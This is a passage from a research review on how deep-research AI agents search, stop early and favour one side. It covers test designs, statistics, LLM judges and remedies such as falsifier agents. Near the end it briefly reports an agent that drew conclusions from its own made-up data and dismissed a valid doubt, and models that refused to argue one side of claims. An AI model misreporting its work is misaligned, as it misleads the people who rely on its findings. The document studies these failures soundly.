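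The main planning error was leaving out part of the request. For example, an agent asked to find full-time jobs might search for jobs without looking for full-time ones. Leaving a condition out of the plan can make a report incomplete, however long the agent searches. OpenAI's agent failed to address 4% of users' conditions, Gemini and Perplexity 18–19%, and Salesforce's open-source agent 28%. Grok's planning wasn't visible. Planned steps that actively departed from the request were much rarer, at 0.4–3.9% of steps.

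For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to later errors came in the first third of the run. But only 0.2–1.8% of planned steps rested on an earlier false claim. On the 50 questions with short answers, the first decisive error was most often an invented claim in a summary partway through the run, rather than a flawed plan.

Zhan and colleagues also found that agents used fewer passages from later searches, even when the later results were more relevant to the question. They suggest that agents settle too early on what they find first. That would be a kind of premature stopping in which the agent keeps searching but no longer takes in the results. But a relevant page can repeat information from an earlier one, which gives the agent little reason to use it.

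They also propose a bias toward repeated evidence, which would put a lone dissenting page at a disadvantage. They grouped similar passages and found that, among highly relevant groups, agents ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones. The difference may come from the counting, because a group counts as used if the agent uses any passage in it. If the small groups held one passage each, and every passage had the same independent chance of being used, agents would ignore about 70% of groups of two. The observed gap is smaller than the gap this would produce, so it is weak evidence of a preference for repetition.

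### Chatbots and false claims

The best contrary evidence comes from a test of chatbots on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?") about each of 15 stories. In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

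The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Russia had shelled a historic monastery, and when asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots corrected the premise. The three-quarters figure combines neutral and leading questions, so it doesn't show how much harm the leading wording did.

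Chatbots were also less likely than search engines to leave the false story entirely unchallenged. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. That standard is generous to search engines, because a user may never click on the one link that challenges the story. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links, although Google's summaries debunked most of the stories. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

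*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a separate NewsGuard audit, found a similar failure rate of 24% for ten Western chatbots on pro-China claims. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer.

Other tests are less favourable. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI that put more than 3,100 questions to four leading chatbots. The study found that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. Much of the gap between this result and NPR's is presumably due to different definitions of failure.

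The findings of the NPR test and *DeepTRACE* are compatible. Fact-checkers had already established that the 15 stories were false, so a good answer should take one side, and *DeepTRACE* would score many such answers as one-sided. A chatbot can also correct a false claim about a monastery and still argue whichever side of the bottled-water debate the user asks for.

### Does a one-sided report mean a one-sided search?

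If a deep-research product's report on magnesium and sleep mentions only benefits, the agent may have searched only for benefits. But a fair search can produce the same report if most web pages on the topic favor magnesium. If nine in ten pages on a topic take one side, an agent that picks five at random will see only that side 59% of the time. According to NPR, a working paper found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

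The agent may also have found the large trial and left it out when writing the report. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, a 2025 study of errors in such reports, attributed 39% of them to writing, 33% to retrieval and 28% to reasoning, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. These figures cover all errors, including invented content, so they don't show how often agents leave out one side of an argument.

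The sources listed with a report can partly show whether the agent found a side that the report leaves out. In *DeepTRACE*, You.com's deep-research reports left 66% of their listed sources uncited, and Perplexity's left 58%. If those sources contain the missing side, the agent found it and didn't use it. But Venkit and colleagues recorded which side each statement took, not which side each source took, so their data can't show whether this happened. GPT-5's deep-research mode cited every source it listed, but it may simply not list the pages it read and rejected.

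Unlike the controlled experiments, the product audits did not compare what an agent retrieved with and without a suggested answer. A model can also add opposing arguments from memory after a one-sided search, so a balanced report doesn't prove that the search was fair.

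## How should a test for biased search and early stopping be built?

The right design depends on what the test is meant to show. To show that a favoured answer changed a search, a researcher has to compare matched runs with and without that answer. To show that an agent stopped too early, the researcher has to know what evidence the agent had and what it could still have found. Each of the main designs so far leaves open at least one rival explanation for its results.

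| Design | Held fixed | Measured | What it can establish | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded hypotheses in fictional worlds (Xiao and Yu) | Question, documents, search tool, budget | Queries, surfacing, opening, answer | A suggested answer changes the search | The agent trusts the user or repeats the user's words |
| Paired collections that differ by one document (*DRNoise*) | Question, true records, search tool | Switches to the planted answer, evidence found | A stated answer changes the outcome | The agent found the refutation and ignored it |
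| Human relevance labels on a fixed collection (BrowseComp-Plus) | Questions, documents, search tool | Recall, and when evidence surfaces | Whether the agent lacked evidence or failed to use it | Agents differ in skill and prior knowledge |
| Step-by-step annotation of trajectories (SeekBench) | Labelling criteria | Quality of evidence at each turn | How often agents answer on weak evidence | The judge mislabelled the evidence |
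| Audits of live products (DeepTRACE) | Questions | Reports and listed sources | What users receive | Most web pages on the topic take one side |

Only the first two designs change one thing and observe the effect. Even then, adding a document can push true records down the rankings. A researcher could control for this by adding a harmless document of the same length and style to the other collection.

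Human labels take a lot of work. For *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), Chen, Ma and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 propose supporting pages for 1,266 questions. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking them, leaving 830 questions. The labels show which documents support the right answer, but not which wrong answer the other documents favour, so they can't directly show that a search was one-sided. They also apply to whole documents, so researchers who split the documents into passages can't use them directly, as *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) points out.

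The search tool has to stay the same throughout the test because it can affect the results as much as the agent does. Chen and colleagues raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% just by replacing keyword search with search by meaning.

Agents may also know the answers already. In *LiveBrowseComp*, six models tried four sets of questions without any tools. Each model got between 20% and 62% of each set right in at least one of four attempts. Using fictional names avoids this problem, as does asking about very recent events, at least until new models learn about those events.

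### Is the query leading?

A researcher can classify a query by its wording, as Leung and Urminsky did, or by its results. Xiao and Yu counted the documents each query returned for either side and classified the query by the majority. This avoids having to judge the wording, but it makes the classification depend on the search engine. "Magnesium sleep benefits" sounds leading, yet it would count as neutral if it returned one document for each side. A test should report both measures, because the wording shows what the agent asked for and the results show what it received. It should also average each measure within a run before averaging across runs, so that a few long runs don't dominate.

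With keyword search, repeating a name brings up documents that contain it, which can look like a preference for that answer. One control is to mention the wrong name in the prompt without suggesting that it is the answer. If this does as much harm as a wrong guess, the agent is probably just repeating words. Another control is to delete the name from the logged queries and rerun them. If the missing counter-evidence now appears, the name was keeping it out.

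Test documents can reveal which side they belong to. Xiao and Yu showed a model pairs of texts from opposing sides and asked which belonged to an unnamed group. For the experiment on result order, the model was right 59% of the time, which is close to chance. For the experiment on hypotheses, it separated the two sides in 93% of pairs, because the researchers had deliberately given them different vocabularies to make queries easier to classify. An agent could notice the same differences.

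### Snippets, hedged answers and missing runs

Snippets can reveal an answer even when the agent opens nothing, as they often did in Xiao and Yu's worlds. BrowseComp-Plus shows agents the first 512 tokens of each result, and for 86.5% of its questions, the answer appears in that part of at least one document. Researchers should therefore record what the snippets revealed separately from what the agent opened, or write snippets that reveal nothing.

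A test should grade hedged answers separately, because counting only wrong answers can make a model look more accurate than it is. When GLM-5 received all the evidence in the prompt, it almost never chose the wrong name. But with one order of documents, it declined to choose in 140 of 200 runs and was right in only 60. With the other order, it declined in 127 of 200 and was right in only 73.

Searching an answer for a candidate's name is also an unreliable way to tell whether the answer chose that candidate. Xiao and Yu counted an answer as adopting the wrong candidate if a judge graded it incorrect and it contained that candidate's name. In a targeted check, they found 20 answers that mentioned the wrong candidate without choosing it. Removing those answers lowered the effect of result order on Opus 5 from 26 to 23 percentage points.

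Leaving out runs that returned no answer can bias the comparison, because the hypothesis may affect which runs fail. A safer method is to calculate the loss of accuracy under the most extreme assumptions about the missing runs. If $m_0$ runs are missing without the hypothesis and $m_1$ with it, out of $n$ worlds, the range of possible losses has width

$$\frac{m_0 + m_1}{n}$$

For Haiku 4.5, three missing runs out of 200 worlds give a range of 1.5 points, from 14.5 to 16. For Fable 5, which Xiao and Yu left out, 94 missing runs give a range of 47 points, from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 30.

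### Can a language model judge the runs?

Reading thousands of trajectories is too much work for people, so researchers often use language models as judges. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested 14 such judges. The researchers planted one error in an agent's trajectory or final report, and two people checked each pair of original and altered versions. A judge succeeded if it scored the original higher.

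| Where the error was | Pairs | Best judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | gpt-oss-120b | 45.7% |
| Tool use | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

A tie counts as a failure, so chance level is not 50%, and a judge that gave every run the same score would get 0%. The results therefore show that judges often missed the error, not that they scored the flawed version higher. Newer models may do better than the judges tested, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

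Judging one step at a time raised GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning errors from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. But judges of whole runs were better at spotting shallow reflection, because that depends on what happened earlier. Premature stopping is probably similar, since a judge can't recognise it without knowing what the agent had already found.

Language models are much more reliable judges when the question is narrow. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked agents' work against written criteria and agreed with a human on 96% of 941 decisions. Xiao and Yu tested seven judges on 330 answers with known correct grades, and each judge graded at least 96.7% correctly. "Does this page say where the director was born?" is therefore a better question for a judge than "Did the agent search enough?"

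Broad questions can also bias tests of stopping toward longer searches. *BabelJudge* (2026) warns that judges may prefer the longer of two trajectories even when the extra steps add nothing. Such a judge would tend to call short searches premature. Showing the judge only the question and the evidence, without the number of steps, reduces that risk.

### How much do identical runs differ?

The same agent can behave very differently on the same question. In *KARL* (2026), an agent answered after 57 steps in one attempt and after seven in another. Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, measured this variation by running an agent ten times on each question. Let $x_i$ be a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the answer given in run $i$. Over $n$ runs, the variation is

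$$V = \frac{1}{2n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

For answers, $V$ is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If six runs return Vantiel and four return Corvane, 24 of the 45 pairs disagree, so $V$ is 0.53. Zhai and colleagues applied the same formula to the findings and citations in each report, after scaling the lists so that long reports don't count for more.

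On 20 questions from *DeepSearchQA*, two runs on the same question gave different answers 62% of the time ($V$ = 0.62). $V$ was 0.83 for findings and 0.62 for citations.

Differences early in a run mattered most. In a separate experiment, Zhai and colleagues added randomness to one part of the agent at a single step. At the lower of two settings, the average variation in answers was 0.51 when they did this at the first step and 0.32 at the third. A seeded hypothesis also acts from the start, so its effects are easy to confuse with those of early random differences. Pagadala and colleagues avoided this confusion by comparing repeated runs without a seeded hypothesis.

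Zhai and colleagues reduced the variation by making the agent write its notes and reasoning in a fixed format and by keeping only the search queries shared by several independent drafts. Together, the changes lowered the average of the three measures from 0.69 to 0.47 and raised accuracy from 24% to 36%. They report the drop in the average as a 22% reduction, but 0.22 is the absolute difference, and the relative reduction is about 32%.

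This remedy is useful to developers, but adding it for a test would change the agent being tested. Even with the model's temperature (the randomness of its word choice) set to zero, the outputs of models accessed through a company's servers can still vary. The alternative is to repeat the runs and average the results for each question. Ten runs on each of 20 questions still provide only 20 independent questions.

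### Working through a paired test

Suppose an agent answers questions about 200 fictional worlds, once without a hypothesis and once with a wrong one. The results are invented.

| | Right with the wrong hypothesis | Not right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Right without a hypothesis | 100 | 30 |
| Not right without one | 10 | 60 |

Only the 40 worlds where the result changed say anything about the direction of the effect. Let $b = 30$ be the worlds the agent got right only without the hypothesis, and $c = 10$ those it got right only with it. The loss of accuracy is

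$$\frac{b - c}{n} = \frac{30 - 10}{200} = 10 \text{ percentage points}$$

and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{38}}{200} \approx 3.1 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 4 to 16 points. Xiao and Yu used Newcombe's interval, which is more reliable when few results change.

McNemar's test asks how surprising a split of 30 to 10 would be if the hypothesis made no difference. Each changed world would then be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

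$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{10} \binom{40}{k} \frac{1}{2^{40}} \approx 0.002$$

Pairing makes the test much more precise. Treating the 65% and 55% as independent samples would give an interval from 0.4 to 19.6 points for the difference.

The evidence that the hypothesis did harm is the excess of 20 losses over gains, not all 30 losses. Some of those 30 worlds would have changed in a second run anyway, just as ten changed in the other direction.

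Testing several models makes it more likely that at least one small $p$-value will appear by chance. With nine $p$-values, Holm's correction compares the smallest with 0.05/9, or about 0.0056, the next with 0.05/8, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. A $p$-value of 0.002 would pass at any rank.

Failing to detect a loss doesn't show that there is none. Xiao and Yu ruled out a meaningful effect only if the 90% interval lay entirely within five points of zero. If five worlds changed in each direction, the estimated loss would be zero and the interval would extend about 2.6 points either side, which is narrow enough. If 20 changed in each direction, the estimate would still be zero, but the interval would extend 5.2 points either side, which is too wide to rule out a meaningful effect.

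Researchers should choose their main measure before seeing the results. Zhang and colleagues planned to compare how often agents answered after four or five failed searches with how often they did so after one or two. But a simulated agent whose stopping depended only on the step number scored +0.5 on that measure, because agents have more failed searches behind them at later steps. They switched to the time-matched contrast, which compares agents at the same step, and tested it again on 300 new questions because they had already seen some results.

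### A protocol

The following test takes 2,800 runs per agent, before any repeats or continued runs.

1. Write 200 fictional questions, each with a right answer, a plausible wrong one and documents supporting both. The evidence for the right answer should be clearly better. Use the same style for both sides, and keep the candidates' names out of titles and snippets. Check that a model can answer when it has all the documents and can't when it has none.

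2. Run each question in six versions, with the same search tool and budget.

| Version | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| No hypothesis | Baseline |
| No hypothesis, run again | Chance differences between runs |
| Wrong hypothesis from the user | Main comparison with the baseline |
| Correct hypothesis from the user | Following any suggestion, right or wrong |
| Wrong name mentioned but not suggested | Repeating words from the prompt |
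| Wrong hypothesis from an earlier assistant, in the same words | Deference to the user |

3. Record the agent's behaviour at each stage. For queries, note the wording, any candidate's name and the balance of the results. Then record whether counter-evidence surfaced, what its snippet revealed, whether the agent opened it, and whether the final answer was right, wrong or a refusal to choose. The result counts as confirmation-biased retrieval only if surfacing or opening falls along with accuracy. If merely mentioning the name does equal harm, a favoured answer is not the likely cause.

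4. Test stopping separately. Start the agent after four completed searches, and vary what those searches found. In half of the histories the records settle the question, and in half a document also states an answer, which should be true as often as false. This gives four combinations. An agent that follows the evidence will answer more often when the records settle the question. An agent that stops at any stated answer will answer more often when a document contains one. Some models block invented histories, as Fable 5 did, so for those the search tool has to produce the four results during the run.

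5. Run each of the four combinations with a stated budget of 10 further actions and again with 20. The evidence is the same at the start, so an agent that typically answers on the tenth action with one budget and the twentieth with the other is stopping by the clock.

6. Decide which stops were premature. In a slightly simplified version of the definition in *DRNoise*, let $A(h_T)$ be the set of answers that still fit the true records the agent had seen when it stopped. A stop is premature if

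$$|A(h_T)| > 1$$

and the agent had enough budget left to find the missing evidence. In the supplier task, this includes naming Brindle Components, the right answer, before ruling out Orison Fabrication. An agent that openly declines to choose has also ended its search early, but should go in a separate category because it hasn't presented a guess as a finding.

To check whether the agent could have found the missing evidence, the test should copy each run at the point where it stopped and make the copy continue. Roh and Han (2026) did something similar in *HALT* with a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B. They listed the facts each question required and used another model to check whether the agent had found them all. On one set of 1,000 questions, 511 runs stopped without finding them all. When the researchers forced those runs to continue, 57% found the remaining facts and accuracy rose from 16.2%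 to 32.3%.

That doesn't show that the agent would have answered better, because a separate model extracted the answers from the retrieved text. A stricter test would let the agent write its own answer after the extra searches. It would also make the agent continue in runs where it already had enough evidence, to measure how much answers change just because the agent gets another attempt.

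## Does making an agent search for opposing evidence help?

Searching for opposing evidence helps many agents recover from a wrong starting guess, but it can make others worse. Xiao and Yu tested six models on questions where the user had guessed wrong, and told the models to look for evidence against their leading answer before finishing. Accuracy rose by 23 to 40 percentage points for four of the models, stayed about the same for Sonnet 4.6, and fell by 10.5 points for MiniMax M2.5.

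### Queries that could prove the answer wrong

Adversarial query generation means writing search queries that are likely to expose a mistake in the current answer. Suppose an agent has read the magazine article and the small trial and now believes that magnesium improves sleep. It would go through five steps.

1. It states its current answer and what should be true if that answer is right. Here, people who take magnesium should sleep better than people who take a placebo.
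2. It writes queries that would succeed if the answer were wrong. If magnesium doesn't work, someone may have published a trial in which it did no better than a placebo.
3. It runs the queries and opens the most relevant results.
4. It compares the evidence for and against the answer by quality, so one large trial with a control group outweighs several articles.
5. It keeps the answer, replaces it or marks it as unsettled, and turns any open points into new queries.

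The second step is the easiest to get wrong.

| Query | Likely results | Can it test the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| magnesium sleep benefits | Articles that recommend magnesium | Barely, because they exist whether or not it works |
| magnesium does not improve sleep | Many of the same articles | Barely, because most of the words still match |
| magnesium sleep debunked | Articles that attack the claim | Barely, because they too exist either way |
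| magnesium placebo insomnia trial | Trials with a control group | Yes, they could go either way |
| placebo effect sleep supplements | Studies of people who slept better on a dummy pill | Partly, by testing another explanation for the small trial |

When a question gives several clues, a good counter-query often comes from a clue that the current candidate fails. *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the author of an article. The agent's first candidate, Mark Eveleigh, had written on the right topic, but the question also called for a hyphenated surname and a past career in law. A search combining those two clues with the publication's name led to the correct author, Ishay Govender-Ypma.

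### Why "not" and "debunked" make poor counter-queries

The word "not" is so common that adding it to a keyword search has little effect on the results. Semantic search can treat a claim and its negation as almost identical because they are about the same subject.

Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, tested several ways of finding contradictions on 188 biomedical claims and 5,183 research abstracts. One system put each claim into 25 templates, such as "no effect of …", and searched by meaning for each. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.023, where a claim scores 1 if the first document listed is correct, 1/2 if the first correct one comes second, and so on. Another system, which scored 0.750, ran an ordinary keyword search, kept only sentences with phrases such as "no evidence of", and used a language model to check whether they contradicted the claim.

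The templates may not be the only problem, because the system also ranked its results by a formula that could place good ones too low. For example, one claim linked the protein ALDH1 to better outcomes in breast cancer, and an abstract in the collection linked it to a poor prognosis. The checking model gave a 99% probability of contradiction when it compared the two texts in one direction and 0% in the other, and the formula averaged the two. Search by meaning also scored 0.766 once it had the same kind of filter, so it can find contradictions.

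The ALDH1 abstract contradicts the claim without using "not" or "no". An agent would be more likely to find it by searching for the opposite claim in positive terms, such as "ALDH1 poor prognosis". The annotators for *MEVER* (2026) took this approach when they negated 300 scientific claims without obvious words such as "not". A model that saw only the claims judged them correctly about 53% of the time, so the wording revealed little about the correct answer.

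Adding "debunked" to a query has the opposite problem, because the search finds criticism whether or not it is deserved. Suppose we reverse the earlier "magnesium sleep benefits" example, so that searching "magnesium sleep debunked" finds a critical page with probability 0.95 if the claim is false and 0.8 if it is true. Finding a critical page should then lower the agent's confidence in the claim only from 50% to 46%.

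Running both queries is less informative than running one neutral search. If the results are independent, there is a 76% chance, whatever the truth, that both queries find a page for their own side and the two pages cancel out. A perfect reasoner who knew only which pages had appeared would be right 57.5% of the time after both searches, the same as after either one alone. After one neutral search, it would be right 85% of the time. Running both queries does protect an agent from false confidence, because the agent ends at 50% confidence instead of 82%. To learn more, it has to read the pages and judge which side has the better evidence.

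Even systems built to find counter-evidence often miss it. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) added documents that support negated claims to an existing test of search engines. One keyword engine and two that search by meaning then covered 21–24% less of the relevant material in their top 20 results. Sahoo and colleagues entered a 2025 competition to find support and contradictions among 30 million medical abstracts. The best run they list scored 15.7 out of 100 for contradictions and 53.4 for support. Human assessors checked eight runs, and three had found no real contradictions.

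### What one extra instruction changed

Xiao and Yu tried two one-sentence instructions. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table shows changes in percentage points compared with runs that had the same wrong guess but no extra instruction.

| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong guess | Seek opposing evidence: runs that opened counter-evidence | Seek opposing evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: runs that opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
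|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Telling agents to seek opposing evidence worked better than telling them to read both sides for each of the four models that improved. An agent that has seen only one candidate can follow the instruction to read both sides by opening a single document. With that instruction, the share of runs in which Qwen3-Next's searches found counter-evidence was 8 percentage points lower, perhaps because the model spent more of its eight tool calls opening documents.

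Both GPT-5.6 models found counter-evidence more often when instructed to seek opposing evidence. With the wrong guess, Sol's searches found it in 34.5% of runs without the instruction and 74% with it, almost the same as with no guess. Luna's rate rose from 20.5% to 55.5%, still below its 76% with no guess.

GLM-5 already opened counter-evidence in about three-quarters of its runs, and the instruction barely changed that. Its accuracy still rose by 30 points, more than the wrong guess had lowered it, so the instruction must have changed how it used the evidence. GLM-5 had also declined to choose an answer in about a fifth of its runs, with or without the guess, and some of the gain may have come from those runs.

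With the instruction, MiniMax opened counter-evidence in 74.5% of runs, the same rate as with no guess, but it still got fewer answers right. Perhaps it had sometimes already settled on the right author and then searched for evidence against that answer. It would have found some, because the collection holds three documents supporting the wrong author. Xiao and Yu did not test this explanation.

Finding more counter-evidence doesn't help an agent that explains it away. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that concluded from its own made-up data that no model could exceed 85% accuracy on a task, even though an earlier version of its experiment had reached 100%. In its write-up, the agent rightly asked whether the data might be harder than real data, but then dismissed the idea for three irrelevant reasons.

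Finding out where an agent goes wrong helps in choosing a remedy for some models but not others. Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next had failed to find or open the counter-evidence, and they improved when they opened it more often. GLM-5 and MiniMax both tended to fail after opening the evidence, but they reacted to the same one-sentence instruction in opposite ways, so developers would have to test the instruction on each model. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory. They compared the instructions only in runs with a wrong guess, so the possible harm to an agent that starts with the right answer is unknown.

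The wording of the instruction probably matters too. *DRNoise* gave GPT-5.4 a general instruction to verify, without asking for opposing evidence, and this helped only modestly.

### A second agent that attacks the answer

An agent that has built an answer over 20 searches still has all that reasoning in its context when it looks for faults in the answer. Dou and colleagues assign the fault-finding to a second agent, called the Falsifier, which receives only a summary of the search so far.

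The main agent stops at intervals and submits its candidate answers, along with the conditions that the right answer must meet. A separate Falsifier tries to refute each candidate. It must look for contradicting evidence before supporting evidence, and it can't reject a candidate based on a snippet alone. Its report gives a verdict of "reject", "survive" or "uncertain", lists the conditions the candidate fails, and suggests new queries. A candidate survives only if direct evidence shows that it meets the key conditions, not just because the Falsifier found nothing against it. The main agent adds the reports to its notes and continues.

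Dou and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, before and after training it to work with the Falsifier.

| Test | Ordinary harness | With the Falsifier | With the Falsifier, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 32.7 | 39.0 | 56.0 |
| GAIA | 65.0 | 62.1 | 72.8 |
| DeepSearchQA | 62.6 | 63.3 | 70.8 |
| xbench-2510 | 45.0 | 49.0 | 58.0 |
| WideSearch | 53.9 | 64.3 | 65.8 |
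| Average | 51.8 | 55.5 | 64.7 |

The Falsifier alone raised the average by 3.7 points, but more than half of that came from WideSearch, which requires collecting large sets of facts and has no single answer to challenge. Without WideSearch, the gain was 2.0 points. A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained 1.7 points on the same four tests.

Training helped much more. The model first learned from records of successful runs with a Falsifier. Reinforcement learning then rewarded right answers and useful steps, such as ruling out a wrong candidate. When Dou and colleagues removed the Falsifier and kept the budget the same, the score fell from 64.7 to 52.8. However, a model that has learned to use the Falsifier's reports may do unusually badly without them.

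A critic that can't search is more limited. In *M-ArtAgent* (2026), which looks for influences between artists, a critic tests three rival explanations but has only the evidence the agent has already collected. If the agent never found the large magnesium trial, such a critic wouldn't find it either. *M-ArtAgent*'s critic and agent also run on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, so they may miss the same problems.

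*Critic-R* (2026) uses a separate model to judge whether search results are adequate and rewrite the query only if they are not. In tests on three sets of general questions, agents of every size did better with any of the critics than with none. But a critic that checks only for adequacy might accept two articles that recommend magnesium without prompting a search for opposing evidence.

Other systems set two searchers against each other. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), two agents with different search tools check the same claim, and each rewrites its queries after reading the other's answer. If they still disagree in the last round, a judge decides. The debate can end early when they agree, so if both start with pages that copy the same error, neither may challenge it. *MAD-Fact* (2025) requires every debater to search before its first statement, to prevent overconfidence.

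### Searching from several answers at once

An agent can also find evidence against its answer by searching for rival answers, since evidence against one answer often supports another. The Dual-Goal prompt used this idea on the number game, and *Explore Before Committing* applies it to web research with a system called HypoSearch.

HypoSearch first decides whether the next step is obvious. If several directions look plausible, it writes up to five hypotheses and starts a separate search from each. The searches don't share information, so an early favourite can't keep the others from being explored, and each search may drop its hypothesis if the evidence favours another answer. Each search returns a summary of its evidence, the conditions it has confirmed, any open questions and its conclusion. Another model then compares the summaries. It is instructed not to rely on a majority vote, because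 several searches may have repeated the same mistake. It either answers or writes better hypotheses for another round.

The table shows accuracy on a small set of BrowseComp questions. The two middle columns are for agents that ran five complete searches without assigned hypotheses.

| Model | One search | Five searches, majority vote | Five searches, most confident answer | HypoSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
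| Kimi K2.5 | 58.3% | 65.0% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 46.7% | 56.7% | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.3% | 61.7% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

Most of the improvement over a single search came from searching more. The scores are all multiples of 1/60, which suggests a set of 60 questions. If so, HypoSearch beat the better of the two alternatives by one question for each model. But it came first in all twelve comparisons across four tests, by 0.5 to 4.4 points, so its advantage is probably real but small. It sometimes did worse than the alternatives when it used fewer than four hypotheses.

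Fact-checking systems can collect evidence for both sides of a claim. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) searches for the claim and its negation, and *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) splits a claim into parts and writes several queries from different angles for each. The effect on verdicts is less clear. In Bakke and Heggelund's test on 500 claims, about half of the evidence differed between the supporting, opposing and balanced versions of the system, but the verdicts hardly changed. The supporting version labelled 4 percentage points more claims "supported" than the original system did, and in the other two versions no label's share changed by more than 0.8 points.

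These are totals, so changes on individual claims could have cancelled out. The balanced version scored 0.522 on a combined measure of evidence and verdicts, the original system 0.518, the opposing version 0.49 and the supporting version 0.48. Bakke and Heggelund never pooled the evidence from the different versions, so their experiment doesn't show whether a system that read both sides would do better.

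It does show that a model may refuse to argue one side of a claim. The model refused to write at least one supporting passage for 94 of the 500 claims, but refused to write an opposing passage for only two. One of the claims it would not support was "5G causes COVID-19". Refusing to support a false claim does little harm by itself, but the same tendency could hide evidence for a true claim that sounds false.

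### False balance on settled questions

An agent that always searches for opposing evidence may give it too much weight. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one. Suppose an agent correctly concludes that 5G does not cause COVID-19. A search for opposing evidence will find false claims that it does, and a report that gives those claims equal space will mislead the reader.

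An agent can search for both sides without presenting them as equals. *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) gives its agent a template with one section for supporting evidence and one for refuting evidence. Either section can state that the search found none, and another section checks the scientific consensus and whether the evidence covers the whole claim. However, the template requires a choice between "supported" and "refuted", which doesn't suit open questions. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also separates the two sides but allows the system to abstain. The system chooses only from passages the search has already found, so it can't correct a one-sided search.

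Another approach is to estimate what all the available documents support, including those the agent didn't open. The method in *Search Shapes Conclusions* predicts what each document supports, then corrects the estimate using the documents the agent opened, allowing for how likely the agent was to open each one. Its error was 60% lower than that of averaging the opened documents. But if most of the available documents repeat a false claim, even a perfect estimate of what they support will favour that claim.

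Pressure from users doesn't always lead models into false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who were sceptical about science, and none became more even-handed. Llama's use of language that asserts the scientific consensus almost tripled. The models were not searching, though, so the test doesn't show how they would respond to search results that supported the user.

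Trying too hard to avoid accepting false claims can bias an agent toward rejecting true ones. *CoVer* (2026) runs an extra check whenever its first verdict is "supported", and rejects evidence that only quotes a rumour or concerns a different person or date. If the evidence fails, the verdict becomes "refuted". "Refuted" verdicts get no such check, so a true claim with poor evidence is marked false. An agent that looks for evidence against only its favoured answer could make the same mistake. Allowing an "uncertain" verdict for incomplete or indirect evidence, as the Falsifier does, may reduce that risk.

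### The cost of looking

With Kimi K2.5 on the small BrowseComp set, HypoSearch got about five more questions right out of 60 than a single search did, but it used 139 tool calls per question instead of 42 and took 294 seconds instead of 238. Across the tests, HypoSearch made about 35% fewer calls than five complete searches. The trained agent that Dou and colleagues paired with a Falsifier averaged 64 searches and 15 page visits.

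Checking for opposing evidence only when there is a reason to could reduce the number of calls an agent makes, but the savings so far are modest. HypoSearch used 139 calls when it decided case by case whether to branch, and 149 when it branched on every question. It also got about two fewer questions right when it branched every time.

Adding a single sentence to the prompt takes far fewer resources. Xiao and Yu's agents had a budget of eight tool calls both with and without the extra instruction, so Luna and Sol recovered most of their lost accuracy by using those calls differently.

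## Can better stopping decisions be trained or enforced?

Better stopping decisions can be both trained and enforced, but most of the evidence shows changes in how much agents search, not in how well they judge when to stop. Lists of requirements have made agents search longer and write fuller reports. Penalties for searching have made small models search far less, often with no loss of accuracy. A developer first has to know whether an agent stops too early or searches too much, because a penalty for searching could make early stopping worse.

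### Stopping when the model is confident

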